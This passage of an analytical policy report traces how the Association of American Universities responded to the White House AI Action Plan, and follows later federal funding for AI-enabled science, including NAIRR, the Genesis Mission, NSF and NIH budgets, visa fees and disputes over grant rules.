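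Some of the ideas were also much older than the AAU's comment. The bill behind NAIRR dates from 2020. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force recommended establishing NAIRR in law, as its co-chair Jay Obernolte recalled at a January 2026 hearing published in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). Congress had already required both the data regulations and the National Secure Data Service project. The AAU sent its June letter to senators only three weeks before the plan came out, probably too late to affect it.

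A match on something that few others had proposed would be better evidence of the AAU's influence. The best candidate is the idea of data observatory teams, although Hourihan cited an essay on the website AI Policy Perspectives in support of it. The plan does not include them. The AAU may still have helped persuade officials that a popular idea had wide support, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

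### Missing deadlines, agencies and money

Stanford HAI counted 103 actions in the plan and found that about a third had no lead agency. None had a timeline for implementation, and it was unclear whether any would receive new funding. Stanford HAI credited the White House with many concrete proposals but warned that the future of others, including the work on interpretability and robustness, was uncertain without more detail.

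The White House named no agency to implement the rules that would most directly bind academics. These rules would require DNA screening, make researchers disclose datasets and change how reviewers treat past data. If each agency writes its own version, a university with grants from five agencies could face five sets of rules.

EDUCAUSE Review focused on funding, noting that the White House had not asked Congress to fund the research investments or the extra training at national laboratories. This implied that agencies would have to pay for them from their existing budgets. EDUCAUSE doubted that they could, especially after the administration had cut their staff. A panel described in the American Enterprise Institute's *A Deep Dive into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* also worried about limited resources and a lack of technical talent in agencies.

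The lack of specific sums is partly excusable, because only Congress can grant the money. But the White House could have promised to request it, and could have set deadlines without any funding. The research provisions have no deadlines like those in its executive order on government purchases of language models, issued the same day. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, that order gave OMB 120 days to issue guidance, and then gave agencies 90 days to adopt procedures.

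The administration gave Congress only a partial answer to these criticisms. At the Senate hearing, Kratsios called the plan "a set of recommended policy actions" and said he did not control individual agencies' budgets. He reported "tremendous progress", but his main examples were AI exports, school education and a review of regulations. On research, he said NSF was already moving ahead with automated laboratories.

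Senator Maria Cantwell then asked in writing how cuts to university research would affect American competitiveness in AI. In his reply to the Senate Commerce Committee, Kratsios did not estimate the effect. He wrote that the administration was refocusing research on national priorities and that its 2026 budget request had preserved funding for AI. He also pointed to $150 million for the Department of Energy's national laboratories to prepare scientific data for AI, from a law passed shortly before the plan, and to a memorandum that made AI the first research priority for 2027. These were real commitments to AI, but the $150 million was for the laboratories, and the memorandum provided no money.

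Several House members were still worried in January 2026 that the budget request would leave agencies without enough money to carry out the plan, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026). Kratsios told them that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". He listed the plan's three main priorities as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He discussed AI for science under the first, and his main example was the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that President Trump created four months after the plan.

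## How did the AAU respond, and what has the government delivered?

No AAU statement on the plan from July or August 2025 has been found. The AAU (2025) arranged a briefing for Congress on AI-enabled science that October, with Hourihan as moderator and speakers from Argonne, Purdue University and IBM, but postponed it because of a government shutdown. The AAU gave its clearest verdict in December, after OSTP asked for ideas on speeding up American science.

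### The December comment

In its reply to OSTP, the AAU applauded the administration's "support for AI-enabled science as identified in the AI Action Plan", citing the NAIRR pilot and the Genesis Mission as examples. It also encouraged OSTP to consider universities as key partners. The last point may have been a polite complaint. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Mark Muro had pointed out that the White House did not mention universities in the plan's sections on AI research and AI-enabled science.

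The AAU had already made most of its specific requests on AI, including full funding for NAIRR, in its March and June letters. By repeating them five months after the plan came out, the AAU implied that the plan had not settled them. One new request was to update the Federal Data Strategy, a first-term Trump policy on how agencies manage their data, to make that data ready for AI.

The AAU was much less happy with the administration's other science policies. It objected to budget requests that would cut high-risk research programmes and centres where universities work with companies. It also opposed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's proposal that the government take half the royalties universities earn from licensing federally funded inventions.

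The AAU's most serious objection was to an executive order of 7 August 2025 on grants. Agencies usually fund the proposals that scientific reviewers rate highly. The AAU warned that the order "would seem to replace" this system with decisions by political appointees. They might favour AI projects, but a laboratory that benefits from one appointee's priorities can lose funding under the next.

### The dispute over money

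The president's 2026 budget request had proposed more money for AI but deep cuts to NSF and NIH. If the proposed 56% cut to NSF had fallen evenly, the AAU's American members would have lost about $2.3 billion a year, based on their 2023 spending. Raj Korpan, another of the scholars writing for Brookings, said the administration had also cancelled more than 1,600 active NSF grants, including some for basic AI research.

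The AAU argues against paying for AI this way because AI-enabled science needs experts in many disciplines. In its December comment, the AAU listed this expertise first among the country's needs, ahead of computing and data. Scientists choose the problems, direct the AI tools and judge the results. If an agency funds a chemistry model but cuts chemistry funding, few people may be able to use the model well. The argument is strongest for experimental sciences, where somebody has to run the laboratory. It will weaken if AI systems take over more of the planning and interpretation.

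Kratsios gave the fullest version of the administration's case in a July 2026 report to the president, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026). American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend together, so he thought the government should adjust its contribution. He also argued that major biomedical breakthroughs had slowed despite huge increases in funding since the 1990s. If he is right, spreading more money across the same fields would achieve less than it used to, and a tool that speeds up all of them could be a better investment.

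Both of his points are open to challenge. Companies spend most of their research money on developing products, which doesn't replace basic science. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, called the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. Even if science has slowed, deep cuts to whole disciplines would not necessarily speed it up.

Congress mostly sided with the universities. The spending laws it passed in January and February 2026 gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before, and raised NIH's budget slightly, to about $48.7 billion.

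But the agencies did not turn all of this money into grants. NSF left $1 billion unspent, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026*. That is more than a tenth of its appropriation, although it may be able to spend some of the money later. NIH made nearly 12% fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before Trump took office, as Knott (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants*.

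The dispute has continued into the 2027 budget. According to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026*, the president asked for a 15% cut to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds physical science at universities and national laboratories, but the House Appropriations Committee proposed a 1% increase. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. When members asked about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, he said he did not know the details but that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. In September Congress passed a temporary funding measure.

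### Institutes, open models and NAIRR

NSF moved fastest on its AI institutes, even though the plan didn't mention them. Within about a week of the plan's release, NSF announced $100 million for five institutes, including a new one for materials science led by Cornell, an AAU member. Zhang put the usual award at about $20 million per institute over five years, so the five together would get about $20 million a year. The proposed cut to NSF was about $5 billion a year, some 250 times as much.

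The agency also kept its promise of a partnership on language models for science. In August 2025 NSF and NVIDIA committed $152 million, slightly more than half of it from NVIDIA, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for researchers. This funding was more practical support for open models than the plan had offered. The Allen Institute usually publishes its training data as well as its weights, so the project could also help academics who study how training shapes a model.

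Progress on NAIRR was more modest. In September 2025 NSF invited proposals to run a NAIRR operations centre, offering up to $35 million in total. The NAIRR Task Force had wanted $60 million a year for a central body alone. At the end of 2025 NAIRR was still a pilot, with no law to establish it permanently, and it depended on NSF's general budget and voluntary contributions from its partners.

The National Secure Data Service was also still a demonstration project in December 2025, when the AAU asked OSTP to work with Congress to continue and expand it. OSTP's progress on the new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan is harder to establish. In July 2026, OSTP and the White House budget office issued a memorandum on research priorities for the 2028 budget, but it contains instructions for agencies' budget requests, not the longer-term strategy the White House had promised.

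### Visas

The AAU had asked for faster visa processing for foreign researchers, but in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which universities use to hire many foreign academics. The AAU joined the US Chamber of Commerce's lawsuit against the fee that October. A federal judge in Washington ruled for the government in December, but other challenges were more successful, and by October 2026 a second judge had blocked the fee, according to AIP.

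The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a new fee for Optional Practical Training, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026*. This programme lets foreign students work in the United States for a limited time after they graduate, and many use it to move from an American PhD to a job in an American laboratory. The House has also passed a defence bill that would keep certain foreign nationals out of the non-public areas of the Department of Energy's laboratories, although the Senate may change it. This restriction could affect university teams with foreign members while the Department of Energy is inviting universities to work with those laboratories on AI.

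### The Genesis Mission

The government's largest effort on AI-enabled science came after the plan. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy would build a platform connecting its supercomputers with federal scientific data. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) called this a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform", in which an AI system uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. The mission is much closer than anything in the plan to the "focused initiative" that the AAU had asked for in March 2025.

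The AAU has been enthusiastic about it. Agarwal's *Research Universities, DOE Kick Off Partnership to Accelerate Science Through AI*, an article on the association's website, describes a summit that the Department of Energy held on 18 February 2026 for leaders from universities and science philanthropy. Three AAU university presidents spoke on a panel: Farnam Jahanian of Carnegie Mellon, Andrea Goldsmith of Stony Brook and Mung Chiang of Purdue. Jahanian cited a heat-resistant aluminium alloy that his university's researchers had found with simulations and machine learning. He also warned that the country would not win the race in AI and science "if we don't win the race for talent". Participants then discussed computing, data, training and partnerships in small groups, and the department said it would use their ideas in deciding what to do next.

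The government made several funding announcements. GovCon Wire, a trade publication for government contractors, lists the early ones. The largest is the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The amounts may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Date | Announcement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Energy Department money for AI models, robotics and autonomous laboratories | More than $320 million |
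| March 2026 | Energy Department call for research proposals | $293 million |
| July 2026 | Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion |
| July 2026 | Contributions from members of a public-private consortium | More than $800 million |
| October 2026 | Computing credits and AI tools from 11 companies | $2.4 billion |

The $5 billion was not all new money. According to Kovac, Kratsios told the House committee that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Some of it also seems to depend on future appropriations, since AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* reported that the Department of Defense planned to commit more than $1.3 billion from 2027 funds that Congress had not yet granted. Agencies may therefore pay for part of Genesis by making fewer ordinary grants.

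Universities did well in the first round of research awards. The Department of Energy awarded more than $250 million to 278 projects, and 142 of the 342 participating institutions were universities. One nuclear energy project will get $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total, leaving an average of less than $1 million for each of the others. That is a useful grant for a research team but won't pay for a large computing cluster. The department also opened the consortium to universities in July, five months after announcing it.

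Several of the mission's research challenges cover things the AAU had wanted. Four agencies are to build autonomous laboratories that scientists anywhere in the country can use. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Energy and Defense are to create shared infrastructure for biomedical data, which the White House had left out of the AI Action Plan. NIH also has its own "Bio Genesis Mission." These are still commitments, and the White House did not say how much funding each challenge would receive or when the facilities would open.

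### *Science: A New Golden Age*

Kratsios published his report to the president on 21 July 2026, the day before the $5 billion announcement. Trump had asked him to rethink American research for a new century, as Vannevar Bush had done in 1945 with *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which led to the creation of NSF. Kratsios wrote that the country depended on "a narrow set of legacy institutions" and that the research system should put individual scientists first.

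He proposed several ways to do this:

- Agencies would offer more fellowships that students can take to the university of their choice, and more long grants for outstanding researchers.
- A reviewer could use a "golden ticket" to champion an unusual proposal that the rest of the panel might reject.
- NSF's new X-Labs, which are temporary teams of professional scientists and engineers, would work on specific obstacles that are too large for one academic laboratory.
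- The government would limit indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings, utilities and administration, and spend the savings on scientific infrastructure.

The administration also wants to fully fund the Genesis Mission and develop AI models for individual scientific fields, according to an OSTP summary in the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report*. The accompanying budget memorandum gave agencies 90 days to explain how they would carry out the recommendations, so their plans were due in October.

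The report has more in common with the AAU's December comment than its language about legacy institutions suggests. Both support riskier research, less paperwork and more study of which funding methods work. The AAU had suggested that agencies make scientific risk an explicit criterion for some awards. AAU members would probably also attract many of the students with portable fellowships.

The proposal on indirect costs is much worse for AAU members. A biology department can't use a grant for experiments if nobody pays for the building, and large research universities have the most buildings to maintain. X-Labs and other independent organisations would also compete with universities for federal money. How much the members lose will depend on whether agencies pay for these funding experiments with new money or with money from existing grants.

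No AAU statement on the report has been found, but other academic groups responded quickly. In *OSTP Releases Report and Recommendations for Reshaping Scientific Enterprise*, Pierce, of the Association of American Medical Colleges, described concern that the changes could hurt large research universities and help justify further cuts to NIH. The AAUP, a professors' association and union, and the American Federation of Teachers accused the White House of taking research money from universities and giving it to AI and private companies. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former OSTP adviser, was calmer, writing in *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* that most of the approaches were not entirely new and that federal agencies or philanthropies already used many of them.

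### October's initiatives and the fight over grant rules

On 8 October 2026 the administration announced $6 billion in science initiatives at a White House summit named after the report. According to AIP, the total included the $2.4 billion that companies had pledged to Genesis, with $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Companies are therefore supplying 40% of the total, in computing credits and AI tools. These could help academics who are short of compute, but professors can't use them to pay postdoctoral researchers.

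The Department of Energy also announced a $100 million fellowship programme for four-year PhDs that combine AI with science or engineering. It addresses the kind of need the AAU had described, but would probably fund only a few hundred students. The AAU does not appear to have commented publicly on these initiatives either.

The AAU has been more vocal about who decides which scientists get grants. In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) proposed a rule that would subject grants to more political review and make it easier to cancel those that don't fit the president's priorities. The University of Washington, an AAU member, asked OMB to withdraw the whole rule and reported that OMB had received 496,769 comments when the comment period closed in July. *Statement on Review of NIH Grants by Political Appointees* (2026), from the AACI, an association of cancer centres, put the share of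 comments opposed at 95%. Kratsios defended the change to Congress, saying that too few grant proposals aimed at groundbreaking ideas and that NSF would still choose on merit.

Congress used its temporary funding measure in September to stop OMB from finalising the rule until mid-December. In November the AAU and more than 100 other organisations wrote to Congress that agencies were getting around the delay, as Knott (2026) reported in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*. They said NSF and the Department of Education had proposed similar rules, and that the Department of Energy, NASA and two other departments were trying to add parts of the OMB rule to their grant policies. NSF, NASA and the Department of Energy are all contributing to the Genesis Mission, so these rules could also apply to the AI grants the AAU has welcomed.
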